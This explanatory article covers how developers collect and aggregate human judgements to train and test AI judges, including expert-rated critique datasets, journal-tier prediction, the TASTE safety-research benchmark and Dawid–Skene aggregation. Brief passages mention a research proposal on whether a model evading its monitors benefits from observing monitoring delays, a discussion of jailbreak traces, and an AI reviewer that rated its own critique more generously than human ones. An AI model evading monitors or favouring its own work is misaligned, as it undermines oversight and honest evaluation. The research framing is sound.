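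The longer run trained on 262 critiques, down from 343 in the shorter one, because the researchers set some aside for validation. By the end, the model's error on new critiques had halved, even though it fitted its training ratings almost perfectly, which would normally suggest it had memorised them, noise included. This result comes from a single split, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Still, it is encouraging for the view that models already have much of the ability they need, and that a small number of careful judgements can bring it out.

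The experiment cannot show that the judge is better than the experts, because it measures success by agreement with their ratings. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the dataset's creators estimate that the best achievable correlation with the ratings is about 0.85. A judge that reached this limit might have learned the experts' shared mistakes as well as their insight.

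### Predicting where research will be published

A model and human experts can be compared on how well they guess where research was published, since neither of them decided it. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to guess which of four prestige tiers a paper's journal belonged to. Experts had sorted the journals into these tiers, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models worked from descriptions of 120 to 150 words, written by a language model, which covered each paper's question, theory, method and claimed contribution but left out the results, authors and journal.

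The first version, *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, appeared in March 2026 and covered only management and economics. The May revision covers eight social sciences and adds a test of GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model. The main results for management did not change:

| Who judged the management papers | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
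| Best of the eleven models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Majority vote of the editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |

The winning model is small by current standards, with 4 billion parameters. In the other fields, the best fine-tuned model scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. The models' confidence was also a good guide to their accuracy. On the tenth of papers where they were most confident, they averaged 94.6% across the eight fields, whereas the human experts' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

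These comparisons exaggerate the difference in judgement, because choosing a tier requires knowing where the boundaries are, and the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of labelled examples. The experts agreed moderately about which papers were better but drew the boundaries in different places. With about three experts rating each paper, the majority vote was still noisy. The general-purpose models often used only part of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the papers in one tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier.

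A simpler test avoids this problem by asking which of two papers appeared in the better journal. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% before training, 77.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 78.7% for GPT-5.2. Its lead on this test was only 6 to 8 points, so the general models could evidently detect much of the difference between papers but had trouble assigning the right tier.

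Reasoning did not help. A model trained with reinforcement learning to reason about the papers scored 40.3%, well below the models that answered immediately, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with extended reasoning than without. This fits Leike's guess that the fuzzy tasks his team had labels for do not benefit from reasoning. However, the reinforcement learning used here is only one way to train a model to reason.

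### Quality, or the habits of journals?

The fine-tuned models may have learned which ideas are good, or they may have learned what each journal tends to publish. A paper's topic alone is a strong clue to where it was published. In the management list, *Leadership Quarterly* belongs to the third tier, so a model could place many papers about leadership correctly without assessing their quality. The sociology list includes tourism and hospitality journals, whose papers a model could easily recognise by subject.

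Gong and colleagues ran several checks, but none settles the question. When they cut the descriptions to about 50 words, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while a smaller model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger model was not relying on polished academic phrasing, but a short summary still reveals the topic. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers. Both journals' preferences and standards of quality could easily have lasted from one period to the other.

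Another result suggests that habits account for a good part of it. Models trained on management papers averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, about the same as models with no special training. Some standards of quality differ between fields, but a general sense of what makes a good research question should transfer better than that.

The second result comes from the 89 management papers on which the experts' vote had a clear winner. For 77.5% of these papers, at least one of the two groups, the experts or a pair of fine-tuned models, chose the right tier. If the models were about as accurate here as on the full set, they and the experts were right on the same papers barely more often than two unrelated judges would be. A model that had learned the experts' judgement with the noise removed should be right especially often where the experts are right, so these models seem to be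 using different information.

The researchers describe publication as a proxy that may favour incremental work and dominant paradigms. Their models can predict the outcomes of a publishing system better than its own editors can. To show that the models are also better judges of ideas, the researchers would need to test whether they can predict something that journals do not control, such as which findings hold up when other people repeat the study.

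### Learning with few or no human labels

If a model already knows a lot about quality, it may need few human judgements, or none. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had a weak model label examples and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They then took the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would have reached with correct labels, and measured how much of it the strong model closed. With a weak model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap on ordinary language tasks, but the basic method closed only about a tenth on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

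In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues went further and trained models without a teacher's labels. Their method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another, for instance by calling each of two answers better than the other. The model should also be able to predict each label from all the others. Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on the reference labels, both on a set of comparisons between chatbot answers and on tasks with known answers.

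The method can bring out an idea of quality that a model already has, but it can't discover what a particular group of people wants. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model marked that preference as important. Labels can also be coherent and still share the same error. For example, labels that always favoured confident prose would be easy to predict and free of contradictions.

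In 2026, Anthropic researchers gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents, which proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. On chat preferences, with small open models as teacher and student, the agents closed nearly all of the gap, while methods tuned by human researchers closed about a quarter. The best method did not produce a significant improvement when the researchers used it to train a full-sized Claude model. The agents also received a score for each attempt, calculated from hidden labels, so their search for a good method depended on those labels even though the student learned without them.

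## How should people be asked for their judgement?

A few hundred expert ratings were enough to improve a judge of philosophical critiques, and researchers still need human judgements to test models that learn without them. So it matters how people give those judgements. A developer has to decide exactly what to ask, whether to collect ratings or comparisons, how much time to allow, and whether raters may consult one another or an AI.

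### Asking experts twice

Methods for getting better judgements from experts are much older than language models. In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, experts answer a question separately, receive feedback on the group's answers, and answer again. They don't meet, so a senior or confident colleague can't dominate. In the newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts each make a private estimate, discuss their differences as a group, and then make a second private estimate without having to agree. The organisers combine these second estimates.

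Baig and colleagues used a similar procedure to build TASTE, their benchmark of judgement about AI safety research. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer what questions might have led to these proposals and to write 80 new proposals for each question. After several rounds of selection, mostly by language models, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal would test whether a model trying to get past its monitors does better if it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

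Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals, four researchers to each question. They first worked alone, spending about six minutes on each proposal and scoring it from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (as good as a full-time safety researcher's). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, for about four minutes per proposal, and each researcher revised their own scores.

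Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This test is stricter than the one at the ALMA telescope, where panel members may have agreed more after meeting only because some deferred to others.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
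| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

### Did the discussion help?

The paper's main result, a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, compares all judgements before the discussion with only the confident ones after it. Without the confidence filter, agreement fell from 53% to 49%, so there is no sign that talking improved the typical judgement. Among confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 60 to 70 comparisons at each stage, a difference of that size could easily be luck.

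Keeping only confident judgements also changes which comparisons are counted. Researchers are probably most confident when one proposal is plainly worse, and other people will notice that too. Only 18% of the comparisons after discussion came from confident judgements. Agreement reached 83% when the researcher's scores also differed by at least two points, but only 18 comparisons, about one in twenty, met both conditions.

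Easy comparisons can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same filters did not work before the discussion. At that stage, confident judgements with a gap of at least two points matched those of the other pair of researchers only 46% of the time. For proposals written for different questions, where there were many more comparisons, they matched 59% of the time before discussion and 79% afterwards. Researchers' confidence seems to have become more informative once they had talked to somebody.

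This has two plausible explanations. Discussion can correct a researcher's misreading and leave them confident in the right answer. Or researchers may become less confident when a partner disagrees, so the judgements they are still confident in are mostly ones the two already agreed on. In that case, discussion helps identify the easy pairs but doesn't improve anyone's judgement, and a second opinion would do the same without any conversation.

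In an appendix, Baig and colleagues tested averaging as an alternative to discussion. They took the judgements that were confident before the discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's original scores. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than the 59% for the researcher's own scores. They conclude that discussion adds something that averaging does not. This is suggestive, but the averaged scores gave only 44 comparisons, and the 68% agreement after discussion benefits from confidence that researchers stated after talking. A fairer alternative to discussion would keep only the comparisons in which both partners had independently preferred the same proposal.

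The result also depends heavily on a few people. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 confident comparisons that did not end in a tie, and that person's agreement was 62%, compared with 59% for all of their original judgements. The six others who were ever confident after a discussion had a combined agreement of about 75% on the other 28. Four of the ten researchers also judged proposals for another 24 questions, which came from a slightly different process. Agreement on these was much lower, so Baig and colleagues judged the data to be of lower quality and excluded it. They may be right, but excluding data because agreement was low raises the reported agreement whether or not the method works.

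Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how the judgements will be used. By the square rule for noisy labels, the 370 original comparisons at 53% contain about as much information as 22 perfect ones, and the 65 confident comparisons at 68% contain about as much as 23. The discussions took two thirds longer than the solo work, so as training data the smaller set offers almost no extra information for the added time. It is much more useful as a small benchmark, where each label has to be reliable.

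### Why the researchers disagreed

The discussions also give a rare record of why experts disagree. Claude Fable 5 summarised the transcripts and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
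| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading is the only cause on this list that is clearly random noise. Better writing, clearer instructions and a search for earlier work could remove another 20%. The two largest causes, 44% together, are stable differences between people. In one case, one researcher liked a simple experiment on whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) leave detectable traces, while the other thought it unoriginal. Both kept their rankings almost unchanged after discussing it.

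These figures probably understate noise. When asked by a colleague to explain a score, a person will give a reason that sounds like a difference in expectations or values, even if they would have scored the proposal differently on another day.

The two stable causes also need different remedies. When people disagree because they expect different results, experiments could show who is right, and people who know the particular area should guess better. Baig and colleagues therefore recommend organising future projects around researchers' narrower specialities. If people weigh novelty and importance differently, a developer has to tell them what weights to use or accept several answers.

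### The finished benchmark

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements that were made after the discussion and had a gap of at least two points, and they let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs of proposals. The scores of researchers in the other discussion pair matched 77% of the labels, which they use as their estimate of human accuracy. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% when they instead chose at random which pairs of proposals to drop to enforce the limit of ten.

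Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, scoring 60% when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. Nearly all the others were indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 points. The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, which worked alone, while the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Two researchers set 65 of the 92 labels, so a model has to predict both good judgement in general and those two people's preferences.

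The wording of the task misled the models more than the people. The instructions told both not to worry about how well a proposal answered the question, but models often judged proposals on that anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models gained 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. On the other 74 pairs, Baig and colleagues report 69% for Fable 5, much closer to the human figure.

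Another test suggests that models can identify novelty, which researchers tend to favour, but give it little weight in their own preferences. Baig and colleagues asked models separately which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. For five leading models, the novelty scores correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences, which followed importance. A model could probably score higher by giving novelty more weight. That would make it a better judge of research only if novelty deserves more weight, and researchers in one field might all overvalue new ideas.

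### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

A developer can also reduce disagreement by asking an easier question. In LMCA, a dataset of conceptual arguments by Cooper and colleagues, raters read a text that defends a position, followed by a critique. They judge how much the critique weakens the argument, not whether the position is true. Cooper and colleagues reason that few large philosophical debates have ever ended, but that both sides often agree on which arguments are important.

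Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

- centrality: how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false;
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims;
- correctness: how much of what it says is true;
- clarity: whether a careful reader can work out what it means;
- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument;
- single issue: whether it sticks to one point;
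- overall: how good it is, starting from strength multiplied by centrality and adjusting for insight, errors and clarity.

The argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs shows why separate scores are useful. One critique wrongly found an "ought" in the first premise, and another was correct. All three raters gave both critiques 1 for centrality, 0 for dead weight and at least 0.9 for clarity, because both clearly attack the point on which the argument depends. But they gave the mistaken critique at most 0.1 for strength and 0.2 for correctness, while giving the correct one 1 for both. A rater giving a single grade might have let clarity and relevance make up for the mistake.

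Claude Opus 4 made the same mistake as the bad critique, which it scored 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall. In its reasoning it noted that the premise describes a belief, but still counted the content of that belief as a hidden "ought". The separate scores show that it misjudged the logic, which a single high grade would not have revealed.

Separate scores can also create disagreements that don't matter. One critique in the dataset argues that approval voting, where people may vote for as many candidates as they like, still requires voters to think strategically. One rater gave the critique 0.94 for strength and 0.34 for centrality, and another gave it 0.55 and 0.50. The products are 0.32 and 0.28, so the two raters had nearly the same opinion but split it differently between the two scores. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they score models.

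Some of LMCA's rules settle hard cases by convention. For instance, if a position is ambiguous, raters should mainly consider the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. Rules like this make raters agree more, but a team using the opposite rule could agree just as well, so the extra agreement is not evidence that the ratings are closer to true quality.

### What re-reading and discussion changed

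LMCA's raters first score critiques without seeing one another's ratings. When their scores are far apart, they discuss the critique, and anyone who has overlooked something adds a new rating and notes the reason. The dataset keeps the original rating, so its users can measure what the discussion changed.

Cooper and colleagues did this for 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings, with instructions to change a score only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed. The table shows how far ratings were from the average of everyone's final ratings, with the gaps in the different scores combined into one measure.

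| Ratings | Average distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Raters' first ratings | 0.081–0.127 |
| Emery Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper's ratings after double-checking | 0.077 |
| Raters' final ratings | 0.058–0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best model at the time | 0.169 |

The raters resolved nearly all their large disagreements. Most had arisen because they read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs. Three remained. One was about a critique which argues that a person born without legs and a person whose legs the government removed at birth are equally unfree to walk. Raters' overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. In another case, raters who held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true came to agree closely on how strong the critique was. This is good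 evidence for the central idea of LMCA, although the raters were close collaborators.

The shrinking distances are weaker evidence, because the final ratings all came from the same conversations and would have moved closer to their own average even if the raters had talked one another into a mistake.

Double-checking provides a better test, because Emery Cooper did it before seeing anybody else's scores. It brought her ratings most of the way to the accuracy everyone reached after the meetings. If much of her initial error disappeared when she reread the critique, that part was probably random noise. However, she made some of the first ratings under earlier versions of the rubric, so part of the improvement may come from clearer rules. Even so, double-checking takes far less of people's time than a meeting of four to six, so a developer should probably try it first.

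It can't remove a rater's stable preferences, which matters in the current version of Cooper and colleagues' dataset because Emery Cooper has rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are only 2,140 ratings in total, so most critiques have only her rating. A model that predicts the scores perfectly will therefore have learned her taste along with her judgement.

Discussion seemed to work much better for LMCA than for TASTE, but the two projects measured different things. LMCA's raters agreed more with the people they had talked to, whereas TASTE tested agreement with people outside the conversation. Nobody has checked whether a second group of philosophers, after its own meetings, would arrive at the same ratings. LMCA's raters could also point to a sentence in a philosophical critique and show that somebody had misread it, while TASTE's safety researchers had to guess the results of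 experiments nobody had run, and had less than half as long to discuss each item.

### Ratings or comparisons?

People can rate each answer on a scale or choose the better of two. Rating requires fewer judgements, since 50 items need only 50 ratings but form 1,225 possible pairs. Ratings also measure how good an answer is, while a comparison shows only which of two is better. The main weakness of ratings is level noise, where one rater's 3 may be another's 4.

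For chatbot answers, ratings and comparisons seem to carry much the same information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two answers from 1 to 5 and then say which was better and by how much. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. A reward model trained on the ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. One trained on the comparisons scored 91.5, or 92.7 when strong preferences counted for more, and one trained on both kinds of data scored 93.7. These differences are small, and the same group at Nvidia later stopped using RewardBench because it contained misleading cues and the best models were close to the maximum score.

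Comparisons might still reveal differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to show. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair and kept the three judgements that agreed most. If five people chose between two answers at random, at least three would always agree, so some of these consistent preferences could be accidental.

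A newer study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger case for comparisons. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by both comparing and rating them, with five experts for each type of painting. On average, two experts' rankings had a correlation of about 0.74 when derived from comparisons and 0.62 when derived from ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, which favoured comparisons, but the difference persisted when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. The difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception, than for technique.

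They still needed ratings, because a ranking can't show whether the best of 50 paintings is a masterpiece or merely the least bad. They used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points for the scale. TASTE similarly used scores to compare proposals for different questions, and these comparisons supplied 74 of its 92 pairs.

Anyone who collects comparisons also has to decide whether to allow ties. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers. After the researchers excluded the person who agreed least with the rest, 63% of the remaining disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually agreed. So people often disagreed about whether a difference was big enough to mention, rather than about which answer was better.

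Wang and colleagues banned ties to make annotators look more closely. Baig and colleagues encouraged ties because they preferred a few clear preferences to many forced ones. Forced choices capture slight preferences but also add random guesses to the data, and nobody can tell the two apart afterwards. Asking annotators how strong their preference is seems a reasonable compromise, since developers can then give "slightly better" less weight.

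### More time and better raters

There is little evidence that slow judgements are better than quick ones, although we would expect them to be. The professionals in GDPval had plenty of time and still agreed no more often than raters of chatbot answers. Emery Cooper's double-checking is the clearest sign that extra time helps. In a side experiment for TASTE, researchers judged longer proposals, of about 500 words, with no discussion or confidence ratings. They agreed about half the time, which is no better than chance. Baig and colleagues thought that the raters had needed more time as well as a discussion. The experiment found no difference between proposals by people and proposals by models, but with agreement that low, it would have found none even if one group were much better.

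Selecting and training raters is the other common remedy. For the original HelpSteer dataset of 2023, annotators had to complete a course and pass trial assignments. For a successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science questions and professional experience for code. They report an agreement score of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and attribute it to their recruitment, quality control and filtering.

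The high score may come mostly from the filtering. In the 2024 data, the same kind of score was 0.49 for the raw judgements. It rose to 0.84 when the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements on each pair and dropped pairs where even those were more than two points apart. It rose to 0.88 when they also dropped pairs with no overall preference. If three people chose at random from the six possible answers, the pairs that survived the two-point rule would still score about 0.8, so a high score after this kind of filtering is weak evidence that the raters are good. The real annotators were not guessing, since the rule removed only 10% of their pairs and would remove 72% of random ones.

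The filter also hides any benefit of expertise. In the 2025 data, science specialists scored 0.894, programmers 0.897 and general annotators 0.896. Testing whether training and qualifications help would require giving the same pairs to trained and untrained raters and comparing their unfiltered judgements. OpenAI's InstructGPT project came close to this, and the contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with each other slightly less often than those who had not taken it.

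### Help from AI

An AI that points out flaws could save raters time and catch errors they would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 which found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes included invented problems. The paper itself studies debate, where a judge reads arguments about an answer before scoring it. Its judge is a weaker language model, so its results don't show whether debate would help people.

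Recent work with human judges is less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people who judged answers with access to an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right. It concludes that it is hard to give such judges meaningful help. A rater who expects the AI to be right may mainly look for reasons to agree with it, even in the cases where it is wrong, which are the ones that need a human judge. When Emery Cooper double-checked her own ratings, she could consult those of the best LLM judges, but felt that they added little to rereading the critique.

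*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial using reviews from the ICLR conference. In one part, an AI read four human reviews and inferred the rating each implied. It matched the reviewer's rating in two cases, but inferred 6 where the reviewer had given 3, and 8 where the reviewer had given 6. The reviewers may have left out their real reasons, or the AI may have been too generous. The AI also seems to have favoured its own critique, which it rated 8 and found no faults in, while it made several complaints about the human critiques. Another concern from the trial is that a critique detailed enough to help a reviewer may anchor their opinion.

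Anchoring is especially harmful when many raters see the same critique. If the critique describes a flaw that doesn't exist and half the raters believe it, they all make the same error. Agreement between raters may also rise, and since agreement is the usual check on quality, the data would look better. A developer can guard against this by collecting ratings before and after showing the critique and keeping both, as Cooper and colleagues do when raters discuss their scores.

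## How should conflicting judgements be combined?

When several people judge the same answer, a developer usually has to combine their judgements into one label or score. The simplest way is to average the scores or take a majority vote. This works well if the raters are about equally reliable, but it gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one.

### Weighting raters by accuracy

If a developer knew how accurate each rater was, choosing the weights would be easy. For a choice between two answers, a rater who is right with probability p should get a weight of

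ln(p / (1 − p)).

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that if raters make their mistakes independently, no method of combining their votes is more accurate on average than weighting each vote according to the rater's accuracy, as follows. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, one at 60% gets 0.41, and one who tosses a coin gets 0. If everyone is equally accurate, the weights are equal and the result is a majority vote.

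Suppose raters A, B and C are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. A's weight is larger than B's and C's combined, so A's answer should stand even when B and C both disagree. Following A gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a majority vote.

Subjective questions, though, have no answer key to measure accuracy against. Doctors face the same problem when they record a patient's symptoms differently and nobody knows who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a solution in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*.

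### Dawid–Skene aggregation

Their method estimates the answers and the raters' error rates in turn:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Use these accuracies as weights to recalculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, counting an answer with a probability of 0.7 as 70% right.

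Suppose A, B and C judge 1,000 pairs of essays, and their votes split exactly as we would expect from their accuracies. All three agree on 390 pairs, C is outvoted on 270, B on 190 and A on 150. These votes are the method's only input.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate of accuracy | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| Second estimate | 83% | 77% | 66% |
| Sixth estimate | 83% | 74% | 61% |
| Final estimate | 90% | 70% | 60% |

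The first estimates overstate the accuracy of B and C, because each rater's own vote helps to decide the majority. By the sixth estimate, A's weight exceeds the combined weight of B and C, so the procedure now follows A on the 150 pairs where they had outvoted A. A is right on 108 of these, and the number of correct verdicts rises from 834 to 900. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and it takes many more rounds to reach the final row.

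The method works without an answer key because better raters agree more with everyone else. If dA and dB are two raters' advantages over a coin toss, they agree at a rate of ½ + 2·dA·dB, which extends the earlier agreement formula to raters of different accuracy. Here A and B agree on 66% of pairs, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. These three rates are enough to work out the three accuracies. (As with the earlier formula, the method has to assume that most raters beat chance. *SkillAggregation* (2024), which uses the method on LLM judges, starts each accuracy at a random value between 0.5 and 1.)

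The only sign that A is better than B is that A agrees with C slightly more often. Chance would rarely hide this difference with 1,000 pairs, but it would roughly a quarter of the time with 100, and the method could then give the worse rater more weight.

Dawid–Skene needs even more data for rating scales. On a five-point scale, the full method estimates how often a rater gives each of the five scores to work that deserves a 1, to work that deserves a 2, and so on, which takes 20 separate numbers per rater. Ahn (2026) tested it in *AGORA* on panels of five LLM judges, comparing their combined scores with human ratings of summaries, chat replies and translations. With 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than the simple mean on all three tasks. With all the items, between 360 and 19,725 per task, it did better on all three.

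Ahn's own method needs only five numbers per judge on such a scale, because it uses the fact that a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. It also uses scores on related criteria, such as coherence and relevance, when estimating each one. It had the best results at both sizes, but the gains were small. For 50 summaries, its correlation with human ratings was 0.545, compared with 0.518 for the mean. Just dropping the highest and lowest of the five scores gave 0.536, so a developer with little data could get most of the benefit that way.

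The benefit also depends on how much the raters differ. In Ahn's theory, if the relative spread in reliability is half as large, the method needs about four times as many items to beat the mean. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) gives an example at the other extreme, in which 100 of 10,000 raters are perfect experts and the rest toss coins. A majority vote would be right about 84% of the time, while Dawid–Skene can identify the experts and make almost no mistakes if there are enough items.

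### When most raters share an error

Dawid–Skene treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so errors that raters share can badly distort its results. Suppose three of five raters pick the more confident-sounding answer 90% of the time, and this answer is better in 60% of pairs. The other two judge quality and pick the better answer 90% of the time.

The three raters agree with one another, so the method estimates that they are about 90% accurate and that the two careful raters are about 60% accurate. The final verdict then follows the majority of the three and is right 59% of the time. A plain majority vote would be right 68% of the time, because the two careful raters would sometimes form a majority with one of the three.

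Language models on a panel also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key for each of the 1,000 questions was the majority of 100 human labels. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and 70.7% for Dawid–Skene. On three other datasets, the accuracy of Dawid–Skene and the majority vote differed by less than a percentage point.

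Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the panel was equivalent to. If the average correlation between judges' errors is φ, k judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the total above about 2.6 (1/0.39). Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

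By the same measure, ten human labels were worth between four and six votes on the three datasets about sentences. This suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' do. But the answer key came from the same people, so any mistake most of them shared counted as correct.

Dawid–Skene can also fail when raters have different specialities. Gao and Zhou describe a crowd in which half of the raters are good at a common type of question and guess on a rare type, while the other half do the opposite. A majority vote works on both types. Dawid–Skene gives most of the weight to the raters who are good at the common type, so it gets many of the rare questions wrong. Similarly, a developer who pools everyday requests with a few philosophical arguments could end up giving philosophers too little weight, even on the philosophical arguments. Estimating accuracy separately for each subject would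 help, but it leaves fewer judgements for each estimate.

### Learning about the raters during training

Dawid–Skene settles on the labels before anyone trains a model on them. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the raters' expertise while they fine-tune the model. They assume that a rater with expertise β, a number between 0 and 1, chooses label y with probability

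β × (the model's probability for y) + (1 − β) / K,

where K is the number of possible labels. A rater with β = 1 labels as the model would, and one with β = 0 guesses. Training adjusts the model and every rater's β together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Labels from a rater with a low β then have little effect on the model.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on four datasets with labels from real annotators. For each dataset, they combined the annotators who agreed most with the answer key and those who agreed least. The table shows test accuracy for a model with 250 million parameters when each item kept all its labels.

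| What people labelled | All labels, unweighted | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points on the first three datasets, across two model sizes and two ways of collecting labels. Its average lead was 1.6 points with several labels per item and 4.2 with one. But with one label per item, the only alternative was to ignore who had written each label, because majority voting and Dawid–Skene need several labels per item. Preference data often has one label per item, so REALM may be most useful for that kind of data.

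REALM made no difference on the Reddit comments, where the trained annotators were all about equally good. The other pools were deliberately chosen to contrast the best and worst annotators, so a developer who has already screened raters should expect smaller gains.

The researchers also simulated three annotators on five sets of multiple-choice questions. REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 set-ups, by 5.0 points on average. The hardest set-ups had one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right only 10% of the time, well below chance. When all three labelled every question, Dawid–Skene gave more weight to the two inaccurate annotators and did even worse than unweighted labels. With a milder mix (90%, 50% and 10%), Dawid–Skene was ahead on four of the five datasets early in training, but REALM overtook it on three of those four with longer training.

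REALM can find the one good annotator even when the other two outnumber them, probably because the language model already has some information about the answers, which makes the good annotator's labels easier to learn. This helps on science questions, but on subjective questions REALM could treat a rater who shares the model's mistakes as an expert.

All these tasks have fixed labels and an answer key, and REALM does not yet apply to free-form answers. Expertise is hardest to estimate when there are only two labels, as in most preference data. On one two-label dataset, REALM estimated an expertise of only 0.28 for an annotator who was right 90% of the time.

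### Why finer ratings reward better methods

Sometimes a developer wants to know how opinion is distributed rather than which answer is right. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) studied how many people one has to ask. They had 39 people in Thailand use an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives of other generations. They then used some of these people's answers to predict the spread of answers in a separate group of 19.

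The simple method, regularised averaging, takes the spread in the small sample and pulls it towards the typical spread across all questions. The more sophisticated one trains a small neural network to predict the separate group's answers from the sample's. Its advantage depended on the scale:

| Scale | Reduction in people needed to match regularised averaging |
|---|---|
| Two points | About 6% (17 people instead of 18) |
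| Five points | 44% (10 people instead of 18) |
| Eleven points | 54% |

Averaging estimates how many people would give a score of at most 2 by counting only how many in the sample did so. A network can also learn that a particular person is usually harsh, so a mildly negative score from them suggests that others will be positive. A two-point scale records both mild and strong dislike as "no", so the network has little extra to learn from.

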